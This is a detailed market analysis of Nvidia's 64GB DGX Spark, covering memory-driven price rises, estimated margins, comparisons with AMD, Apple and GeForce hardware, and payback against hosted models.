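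A list price is also of little use to buyers when the machine is out of stock. In early October, Olšan, in *Nvidia „zlevnila“ svůj Arm počítač DGX Spark*, found 128GB machines listed on Nvidia's website for about $6,000 to $8,000, all sold out. The cheapest was an Asus with a 1TB drive for $5,999.

Nvidia kept the list price at $4,699 until October, even though memory prices rose most in the first half of the year. This was probably because Nvidia and the shops were still selling machines built with cheaper memory. Nvidia may also have had a contract that fixed its memory price for some months. Either way, it eventually had to pay the higher price, and buyers saw several quarters of increases at once.

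### What an extra gigabyte costs

The simplest way to estimate what Nvidia charges for memory is to compare the two versions:

($6,995 − $4,999) ÷ 64 ≈ $31 per gigabyte

With a list price of $6,950, the result would be about $30. But the Asus machine gives a very different answer:

($5,999 − $4,999) ÷ 64 ≈ $16 per gigabyte

The estimated contract price of $20 to $25 lies between the two, so by the first calculation buyers pay more for the extra memory than it costs, and by the second they pay less.

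The drives account for part of the price difference. Nvidia's 128GB unit has 4TB of storage and costs $996 more than the Asus, which has 1TB. If storage explains the whole difference, each extra terabyte costs $332. The drive in a 64GB machine depends on the maker. heise's *AI Workstation Nvidia DGX Spark* pointed out after the first price rise that flash storage had become expensive too. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for flash would rise by 55 to 60% in the first quarter of 2026, 70 to 75% in the second and 15 to 20% in the fourth. Those three quarters alone would triple the price.

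The sellers also differ, and Asus may accept a smaller profit than Nvidia or may have bought its memory earlier. A company can also charge more for a 128GB machine because it runs models that don't fit on the smaller one, whatever the memory costs. Because the $5,999 Asus was sold out, Asus might have set a higher price for the next batch.

Subtracting the estimated cost of the memory from each machine's price is more useful. The table uses $3.30 per gigabyte for the launch model, $10 for February 2026 and $20 to $25 for October 2026.

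| Machine | Price | Estimated memory cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128GB, October 2025 | $3,999 | about $430 | about $3,570 |
| 128GB, February 2026 | $4,699 | $1,280 | about $3,420 |
| 128GB, October 2026 | $6,995 | $2,560–3,200 | $3,800–4,440 |
| 128GB Asus with 1TB drive, October 2026 | $5,999 | $2,560–3,200 | $2,800–3,440 |
| 64GB, October 2026 | $4,999 | $1,280–1,600 | $3,400–3,720 |

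The remainder covers everything else, including the GB10, the network adapter, the drive, assembly, and Nvidia's and the seller's profits. It is about the same for the 64GB version as for the original machine. By this estimate, 64GB of memory now costs three to four times as much as 128GB did at launch, which alone could explain why the 64GB version costs $1,000 more than the original did.

The launch estimate of $3.30 per gigabyte is probably somewhat low because memory prices were already rising during 2025. If Nvidia paid $5 per gigabyte, the memory in the first machines cost $640, which left about $3,360 of the launch price. Today's 64GB price would then leave up to $360 more after the cost of memory.

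Nvidia has raised other prices by similar amounts per gigabyte of memory. In July 2026, Notebookcheck reported increases across Jetson, Nvidia's line of small computers for robots and other devices. The AGX Thor developer kit, which also has 128GB, went from $3,499 to $5,499, or about $16 more per gigabyte. The Orin Nano Super kit, with 8GB, went from $249 to $399, or about $19 more per gigabyte. By then, the estimated contract price of memory had risen by about $17 per gigabyte. Nvidia gave no reason for the Jetson increases, but they are consistent with it passing on the higher cost of memory.

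### Is the 64GB version more affordable?

Nvidia presents the 64GB version as a more affordable way to get a DGX Spark and says it gives developers more options for local AI. Gavois asks how less memory can mean more options, and what the machine is more affordable than. Olšan finds it bizarre to present the machine as a price cut when the 128GB version originally cost $3,999.

The claim is true compared with what Nvidia sold in October 2026. The 64GB version costs $1,996, or 29%, less than Nvidia's 128GB unit. Buyers can no longer get the old price, so someone who wants to run Qwen3.8-27B, which fits easily in 64GB, does save that much by choosing the smaller version.

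But the smaller version is worse value for anyone who needs memory. The whole machine costs $78 per gigabyte of memory, compared with $55 for Nvidia's 128GB version now and $31 for that version at launch. Gavois and Olšan are right that buyers now pay more and get less. The 64GB version lowers the DGX Spark's starting price, but that price is still higher than it was a year ago.

Critics also object to Nvidia blaming a shortage that it helped to create. Gavois argues that Nvidia is largely responsible because its data-centre chips need more and more HBM. There is good evidence that Nvidia's data-centre demand is connected to the shortage. S&P Global reports that Micron began shipping HBM4, the newest generation, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in March 2026, and that production was growing about twice as fast as it had for the previous generation. The main processor in those systems also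 uses LPDDR5X, so Nvidia's data-centre business competes with the DGX Spark for the same kind of memory.

It is harder to establish how much of the shortage Nvidia caused. Cloud companies also buy HBM for AI chips they design themselves, and they need DDR5 for ordinary servers. If Nvidia sold fewer chips, its customers would probably buy more from its competitors, whose chips need memory too. Demand for AI computing therefore explains the shortage better than the decisions of one company. Still, Nvidia is the largest supplier of that computing, and its products are among the main reasons for the constraints, so calling them "industry wide" is incomplete.

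### Does Nvidia earn more on each machine?

Olšan suspects that Nvidia raised the price to protect its profits, noting that the company's gross margin averages 75%. Gross margin is the share of the price left after paying the direct costs of making a product. He also wonders whether Nvidia earns more on the 64GB version than it did on the original, but says nobody can tell without knowing what the parts cost.

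The 64GB version costs $1,000 more than the original, and by the estimates above, its memory costs about $850 to $1,170 more. If all other costs had stayed the same, Nvidia and its partner together would earn between $170 less and $150 more per machine. If memory cost more at launch than estimated, they would do slightly better. Their combined profit in dollars has probably not changed much, although the partner now takes a share that Nvidia kept when it sold its own unit.

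The margin has probably fallen as a percentage of the price. If the original DGX Spark had earned Nvidia's average margin of 75%, it would have cost about $1,000 to make, leaving $3,000. The 64GB version would then cost $1,850 to $2,170 to make, and a 75% margin would require a price of about $7,400 to $8,700. At $4,999, the margin would be 57 to 63%, shared between Nvidia and the partner. Only the companies know the original's actual margin, but whatever it was, the percentage would fall if the profit in dollars stayed the same.

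The 128GB version looks more profitable. Its list price has risen by $2,996 since launch, while its memory costs about $2,130 to $2,770 more. That leaves about $230 to $870 to cover other cost increases, including the 4TB drive's. If the drive's flash chips cost $200 at launch, for example, they would now cost at least $600. So Nvidia may be earning a few hundred dollars more on each 128GB machine, or nothing extra.

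Settling the question would require knowing what Nvidia or its partners paid per gigabyte for each batch of memory, in 2025 and now. It would also require knowing what Nvidia charges partners for the GB10, and whether that price includes the memory. A firm that takes products apart to estimate their costs could supply part of the answer, but it couldn't see the contracts. Nvidia's company-wide margin is of little use because it mostly reflects data-centre products, which sell in far larger amounts.

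So far, the price increases are broadly consistent with Nvidia's explanation that memory is responsible. If LPDDR5X becomes much cheaper and the DGX Spark does not, that explanation will be harder to defend.

Memory makers are much more clearly profiting. Micron forecast a gross margin of 86.25% on revenue of $61.5 billion for a single quarter, so making its products would cost less than 14 cents per dollar of revenue. At that margin, the memory in a 64GB DGX Spark, which has an estimated price of $1,280 to $1,600, would cost about $180 to $220 to make. The forecast covers everything Micron sells, so its margin on LPDDR5X could be higher or lower.

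### Prices and stock since 23 October

The six makers of the 64GB version set their own prices, and Nvidia's $4,999 is the minimum. Before sales began, Olšan put the starting price in the Czech Republic at 132,000 koruna, or about €5,480, including sales tax.

There is more evidence for Dell's machine, which StorageReview had tested by late November, than for the others. Voltgrid News's headline about the test gave the price only as under $6,000, so the tested unit may have cost more than the minimum. A review also doesn't show that ordinary buyers can get the machine quickly, since manufacturers often lend computers to reviewers.

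Prices and delivery times for the other five makers' machines are harder to establish. Buyers have some reason for caution, because prices for the 128GB version on Nvidia's website varied by about $2,000 in early October and none of the machines was in stock. A buyer would need a firm delivery date for each offer before comparing them.

Waiting for a lower price looks risky. If LPDDR5X follows TrendForce's forecasts for conventional DRAM, the memory in a 64GB machine will cost about $100 to $500 more by the end of 2027, and the memory in a 128GB machine $200 to $1,000 more. Makers might absorb some of the increase, and shops that bought stock early may keep their old prices for a while, as they did for most of 2026.

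## What the same money buys elsewhere

A buyer with about $5,000 in late 2026 could also choose a Windows PC with a similar Nvidia chip, an AMD mini PC, a Mac, or an ordinary PC with a fast graphics card. Most of the AMD and Apple machines in the table below cost less than the 64GB DGX Spark, and some have twice its memory, but they lack CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that most AI programs are written for first.

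The AMD and RTX Spark prices come from Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026), which checked the makers' US stores on 28 November. Apple's prices come from Daring Fireball's *Memory and Storage Configurations and Pricing for the New Mac Minis* (2026). The speeds are for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with one request at a time. Dilmegani, writing for the research site AIMultiple, took them from the spreadsheet behind LMSYS's October 2025 tests. A dash means LMSYS did not test the machine.

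| Machine | Price and date | Memory | Bandwidth | gpt-oss-20b (tokens/s) | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, 64GB | from $4,999, October 2026 | 64GB | 273GB/s | should match the 128GB version | CUDA, Linux |
| Two DGX Sparks, 64GB each | from $9,998, October 2026 | 2 × 64GB | 2 × 273GB/s | — | CUDA, Linux |
| DGX Spark, 128GB | $6,995, October 2026 | 128GB | 273GB/s | 60.9 | CUDA, Linux |
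| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | $5,999.99, November 2026 | 128GB | unconfirmed | — | CUDA, Windows |
| GMKtec EVO-X2 (AMD) | $3,499.99, November 2026 | 128GB | about 256GB/s | — | no CUDA, Windows or Linux |
| Mac mini, M5 Pro | $2,700, August 2026 | 64GB | 307GB/s | 46.9 with the older M4 Pro | no CUDA, macOS |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | $3,200, August 2026 | 64GB | 614GB/s | — | no CUDA, macOS |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | $4,800, August 2026 | 128GB | 614GB/s | — | no CUDA, macOS |
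| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | $5,500, August 2026 | 96GB | 1,200GB/s | — | no CUDA, macOS |
| GeForce RTX 5090, card only | $1,999 at launch, January 2025 | 32GB | 1,792GB/s | 205.5 | CUDA, needs a PC |

The Macs at these prices have only 512GB of storage, except the M5 Ultra, which has 1TB. The GMKtec also has 1TB, and the Surface has 2TB.

### Two 64GB machines or one with 128GB?

Two 64GB machines cost at least $9,998, which is $3,003 (43%) more than Nvidia's 128GB unit. Together they have the same amount of memory and twice the bandwidth.

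How much more two 64GB machines cost than one 128GB machine depends on which 128GB machine the buyer can get. On 28 November, Voltgrid News found an Asus listed at $5,999 but out of stock, and a Dell with a 2TB drive in stock at $7,901. Two 64GB machines cost 67% more than the Asus and 27% more than the Dell.

Whether the pair is good value for speed depends on the model. The pair costs 43% more, and Nvidia claims it runs Qwen3.8-27B up to 70% faster. For gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, StorageReview measured a 37% gain in speed, slightly less than the increase in price.

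The pair suits a developer who mainly runs models of around 30 billion parameters and wants more speed, or a small office that would rather have two independent machines most of the time. It also suits someone who can only spend $5,000 now. But anyone who expects to need 128GB will pay about $3,000 more by buying it in two stages.

The single 128GB machine suits people who want to run one model of around 120 billion parameters without setting up a cluster. It is also simpler to use for fine-tuning and cheaper to expand, since two of them provide 256GB for $13,990, while four 64GB machines cost $19,996. NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026) describes running DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, on two linked DGX Sparks. These were 128GB machines, the only version Nvidia sold at the time. At 5 bits per parameter, the model's weights take about 178GB, so an owner of 64GB machines would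 need four.

### RTX Spark

The RTX Spark is easy to confuse with the DGX Spark, and the two have similar specifications on paper. Walker lists the RTX Spark with a 20-core Nvidia processor, a Blackwell graphics processor with 6,144 cores, up to 128GB of unified memory and up to 1 petaFLOP of compute, the same peak that Nvidia gives for the DGX Spark's GB10 chip. Asus, Dell and MSI began selling RTX Spark desktops on 18 November, a month after the first laptops.

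The main difference is that RTX Spark machines run Windows rather than Linux. Nvidia sells them for games, photo and video editing, and AI. Asus makes both kinds. ASUS's *ProArt GR1X Mini PC* describes the RTX Spark model as being for creators who want AI agents in programs such as Adobe's, and the GB10 model as a Linux workstation for AI development. CUDA runs natively on both. Windows owners can also use Linux development tools through Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux inside Windows.

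Walker mentions ten-gigabit Ethernet on the RTX Spark desktops but no ConnectX-7 adapter. Ten gigabits per second is 1.25GB/s, a twentieth of what the DGX Spark's fast ports carry, and ordinary Ethernet also adds more delay to each message. Splitting one model across two RTX Sparks would be much less practical than splitting it across two DGX Sparks. Nvidia offers RTX Spark owners a free program called PAIR, which sends separate requests to whichever PC on the home network is available. That can help an agent with several subagents, but each PC still has to hold a complete model.

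Dell's prices suggest what these differences cost. With 128GB of memory and a 2TB drive, its RTX Spark desktop costs $7,590 and its GB10 machine $7,901. That $311 is a small premium for a buyer who intends to link machines. Microsoft's Surface, with the same memory and drive size, costs $1,590 less than Dell's RTX Spark desktop, so the choice of maker affects the price far more than the choice between the two Nvidia chips.

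The closest rival to the 64GB DGX Spark would be an RTX Spark desktop with 64GB. Such a machine is possible, since Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* (2026) reports that makers can fit the faster version of the chip with 24GB to 128GB. A second version, for laptops only, has fewer cores and 24GB or 32GB. GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99* puts the entry price for the laptops at about half that of the 64GB DGX Spark. A 32GB laptop can hold the 20.6GB NVFP4 file of Qwen3.8-27B, but Windows and the KV cache must share the remaining 11GB or so. A 24GB laptop would leave only about 3GB for both, so running the model on one is hardly worth trying.

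### AMD mini PCs

AMD's Strix Halo chips, sold as the Ryzen AI Max+ series, also have unified memory and are the cheapest way to get a lot of it. The GMKtec EVO-X2 with 128GB and a 1TB drive costs $1,499 less than the 64GB DGX Spark, and it can hold Laguna S 2.1 and other models of around 120 billion parameters that don't fit on the Spark. Beelink's GTR9 Pro 495, which has a newer AMD chip, costs $4,799 with 128GB and a 2TB drive.

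The smaller EVO-X2 would be cheaper still. GMKtec lists a 64GB option, with a reported price of $2,349 that remains unconfirmed. It is at least plausible. The 128GB version with a 2TB drive costs about $3,650, so the extra 64GB would cost

($3,650 − $2,349) ÷ 64 ≈ $20 per gigabyte

which is at the low end of the estimated contract price for this kind of memory. If the price is right, two of these machines cost less than one 64GB DGX Spark.

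AMD machines have become more expensive too. Notebookcheck reports that GMKtec launched the EVO-X3, which has the same chip in a new case, at $3,600 with 128GB and 2TB, twice the launch price of an EVO-X2 with the same memory and drive. AMD machines with 192GB are now available for models too large for 128GB, according to Amir (2026) in *Asus ProArt GR1X joins a crowded RTX Spark field*. In principle, that is enough for Inkling-Small, which is about 173GB, with little room to spare.

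Decode speed should be close to the DGX Spark's. GMKtec gives a memory speed of 8,000 million transfers per second, and Strix Halo has the same 256-bit connection as the GB10:

32 bytes × 8.0 billion per second = 256GB/s

That is 6% less than 273GB/s. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* tested an AMD machine with one of these chips against a DGX Spark and a Mac Studio. All three generated about six or seven tokens per second with Llama 3.1 70B stored at 3 bits. HotHardware thought nobody would enjoy using a model at that speed.

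The DGX Spark has a clearer lead in prefill because its graphics processor does more arithmetic per second. This matters more for agents that read whole code projects than for people who ask short questions. The AMD chips, however, can run ordinary PC software, including Windows, without needing Arm versions.

### Apple's desktops

Apple offers much more memory bandwidth for the money. Apple's *Mac Studio* page lists up to 614GB/s for the M5 Max and 1.2TB/s for the M5 Ultra. The 64GB M5 Max model therefore has 2.2 times the bandwidth of the DGX Spark and costs $1,799 less. Even the 128GB model is $199 cheaper than the 64GB DGX Spark.

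This comparison depends on storage, because Apple charges a lot for it. A 64GB Mac Studio costs $3,500 with a 1TB drive, $4,000 with 2TB and $5,000 with 4TB. If the 64GB DGX Spark comes with 1TB, the Mac is about $1,500 cheaper, but if it comes with 4TB, they cost the same. With 128GB of memory and 4TB of storage, the Mac costs $6,600 and Nvidia's own unit costs $6,995.

Generation speed doesn't rise in proportion to memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware (2026) used llama.cpp to run three 4-bit models on a Mac Studio with the older M4 Max and on GB10 and Strix Halo machines. The M4 Max has twice the GB10's bandwidth, but it generated only 27% to 82% more tokens per second, depending on the model.

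If the M5 Max uses its bandwidth as efficiently as its predecessor did, it should be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as a GB10. It would then run Qwen3.8-27B at roughly 16 to 23 tokens per second, compared with 11 on the 64GB DGX Spark. The difference would be noticeable in every answer, and matching it would take two linked DGX Sparks.

The M4 Max read prompts more slowly than the GB10, particularly long ones. Tom's Hardware gave both machines the same job with gpt-oss-120b, which was to process a 2,048-token prompt on top of 32,768 tokens of earlier text and then write 1,024 tokens. The GB10 finished much sooner and used less energy in total, even though it wrote more slowly. HotHardware saw a similar weakness in a Mac Studio running Llama 3.1 70B at 4 bits, which was the fastest of three machines until it had trouble with a 64,000-token prompt. The M5 chips may have narrowed this gap, so a test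 of the M5 Max's prompt-reading speed (prefill) would help a buyer whose agents read long documents decide.

The Mac mini with the M5 Pro is the cheapest 64GB machine here with a confirmed price. Popular Science gives its memory bandwidth as 307GB/s, about 12% more than the DGX Spark's. The older M4 Pro had the same 273GB/s as the DGX Spark but ran gpt-oss-20b at 46.9 tokens per second, compared with the Spark's 60.9. With its higher bandwidth, the M5 Pro would probably reach about 53. The M5 Pro Mac mini costs $2,299 less than the 64GB DGX Spark and is perhaps an eighth slower on that model.

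The M5 Ultra Mac Studio with 96GB costs $501 more than the 64GB DGX Spark and has 50% more memory and more than four times the bandwidth. Laguna S 2.1 would leave about 22GB for macOS, the cache and everything else. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* concludes that the M5 Ultra is faster than the DGX Spark, although the test machine had 256GB of memory and cost $12,299.

Apple has also weakened an older argument for the DGX Spark. In October 2025, *DGX Spark vs. Mac Studio*, a personal blog post, said that Macs had no fast way to link together. Popular Science now describes a feature for clustering Macs over Thunderbolt 5, which the M5 Pro mini has but the cheaper M6 mini lacks.

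### One fast graphics card

A graphics card has less memory than any of these machines, but it is much faster. The GeForce RTX 5090 has 32GB at 1,792GB/s, 6.6 times the DGX Spark's bandwidth. It ran gpt-oss-20b 3.4 times as fast in the LMSYS tests. Even the RTX 5080, with 16GB, was 2.3 times as fast. The gain should be larger with a dense model. With Qwen3.8-27B in a 17GB format, the ceiling is

1,792 ÷ 17 ≈ 105 tokens per second

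compared with 16 on the DGX Spark.

Qwen3.8-27B does fit on the card. Its NVFP4 file leaves 11.4GB of memory free, enough for an agent's 120,000-token cache, which takes about 8GB. A cache of the full normal length fits only if the owner stores it at 8 bits. The 8-bit version of the model itself leaves room for little more than short tasks. 李 also writes, in *英伟达推出64GB版DGX Spark，内存砍半，4999美元起售，128GB版涨价至6950美元* (in Chinese), that the newest dense models run in about 32GB but reach the limits of that memory when handling long texts.

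The models Nvidia calls good enough for local agents also fit on its fastest consumer card, which weakens its case for the 64GB version. Nvidia's simplified agent setup on Windows requires a card with only 24GB. The DGX Spark's extra memory is useful when the owner wants 8-bit weights, several agents with long caches, or two models loaded at once.

The card's launch price is a poor guide to its cost at the end of 2026, and a buyer without a suitable PC must also buy one. If the card and PC together cost less than $4,999, they are a better buy for a single user of Qwen3.8-27B who doesn't mind a large, noisy computer. Nvidia rates the card alone at 575 watts, more than three times what a DGX Spark uses under load.

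Professional cards offer more memory. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96GB and ran gpt-oss-20b at 215.2 tokens per second, but it costs much more than the DGX Spark.

### What CUDA is worth

Nvidia has developed CUDA for almost twenty years, and AI researchers usually write and test their code on it, so new models and training methods tend to work on Nvidia chips first. Versions for AMD's software or Apple's MLX framework may come days or months later, or never. Tom's Hardware generally prefers GB10 machines for developing AI programs, citing their broad software compatibility, even though they don't generate text especially fast.

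How much this is worth depends on how the owner uses the machine. Someone who downloads popular models and chats with them through Ollama or llama.cpp gains almost nothing, because both programs run on all these machines. In *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development*, Raschka found a DGX Spark and an M4 Pro Mac mini comparable when running gpt-oss-20b in Ollama. The DGX Spark's advantage for that use was room for larger models, and the 64GB version has less of it.

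The DGX Spark costs about $1,500 more than a 64GB Mac Studio with a 1TB drive. For a developer whose time is worth $75 an hour, avoiding 20 hours of fixing incompatible software would make up the difference. Someone who writes CUDA code, fine-tunes new models or prepares programs for Nvidia servers could save that much time in the first month, while someone who works with three well-supported models might never save it.

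CUDA is a reason to buy Nvidia hardware, but only partly a reason to buy this machine, because an RTX 5090 and an RTX Spark run it too. The DGX Spark adds DGX OS and fast network ports. Tom's Hardware called the first DGX Spark, which had 128GB and cost $4,000, "plenty competitive" with other products on the market. The 64GB model costs $4,999 for half the memory, so a buyer has to value the software more to justify the price.

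### Paying for a hosted model

An owner of any of these machines could instead pay a provider to run the same open model. The time until the machine has paid for itself is

months = price of machine ÷ (monthly hosted bill − monthly electricity bill)

Nvidia's figure for Qwen3.8-27B on one 64GB machine is about 12 tokens per second. In a month of 30 days without a pause, that makes

12 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 31 million tokens

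If a hosted model costs $1 per million tokens, the machine replaces a bill of $31 a month. Without counting electricity, it would take 161 months, or more than 13 years, to recover the $4,999 price.

Including electricity raises the payback time to almost 33 years. *DGX Spark vs. Mac Studio* gives the machine's typical power use under AI load as 170 watts, which comes to 122 kilowatt-hours a month, or about $18 at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner then saves only $13 a month. Electricity alone costs 59 cents per million tokens, so if a provider charges less than that, the machine never pays for itself this way.

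The calculation changes when the machine uses its spare computing power. The table repeats it for eight requests at once, as in StorageReview's test, and for a single request with drafting, at the speed OpenZeka reported. The last row is based on OpenZeka's test with 64 short requests, in which a single 128GB machine produced about 300 tokens per second. Hosted prices differ between providers and change often, so the last column gives the price at which the machine would pay for itself in three years, which readers can compare with a provider's current price.

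| Use, day and night | Tokens per second | Million tokens a month | Payback at $1 per million | Hosted price for payback in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 12 | 31 | 32.7 years | $5.06 per million |
| Eight requests | 35.3 | 91 | 5.7 years | $1.72 |
| One request with drafting | 48 | 124 | 3.9 years | $1.26 |
| 64 short requests | about 300 | 778 | 7 months | $0.20 |

The machine can save money only for someone with a lot of work that can run in parallel, such as sorting or summarizing hundreds of thousands of short documents. Few people have that much work every day. If the machine handles eight requests at once for eight hours a day, 22 days a month, it generates about 22 million tokens a month. At $1 per million tokens, it would take 23 years to pay for itself.

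These figures count only the tokens a model writes, so they understate what the DGX Spark saves. Providers commonly charge for tokens the model reads as well, at a lower rate, and agents read far more than they write. Suppose a provider charges $1 per million tokens written and 25 cents per million read, and an agent reads eight tokens for each one it writes, as in StorageReview's test. The hosted bill is then $3 for every million tokens written. Handling one request at a time, the Spark would pay for itself in about 6 years instead of almost 33, allowing for the time it spends processing prompts. Discounts for text the provider has already processed would make the payback time longer.

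Many buyers would not choose the same open model if they paid for a hosted one, though. IDC (2026), a market research firm, points out that the best models are available only from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and expects open models to "likely always trail the frontier". The price of a 64GB DGX Spark would cover a $100-a-month subscription for more than four years, including the provider's newer models as they came out. Owners can also combine local and hosted models with Nvidia's Switchyard software, which sends everyday tasks to the local model and harder ones to the cloud. Walker says Switchyard is now available in the agent program Hermes.

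### What the sum leaves out

The formula doesn't account for privacy. A law firm or clinic that isn't allowed to send its files to an outside company can't use the cheaper hosted model, so it can only compare the Spark with other local machines. The same is true for people who need a model on a ship or at a site without a dependable connection.

A Spark owner can also fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B, training adapters overnight as often as necessary, while each failed attempt on rented hardware adds to the bill. People learning to train models fail often, so they may value this more than any saving on tokens.

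If the owner sells the machine for $2,000 after three years, its net cost is $2,999. With eight requests running the whole time, that lowers the break-even hosted price from $1.72 to $1.11 per million tokens. But a buyer in late 2026 is paying shortage prices for memory, and the machine's resale value would drop if those prices fell.

But the owner has to set up and update the machine, pay for repairs after the warranty ends, and accept the risk that the next good open model will need more than 64GB. A hosted customer can switch models by changing a line in a settings file.
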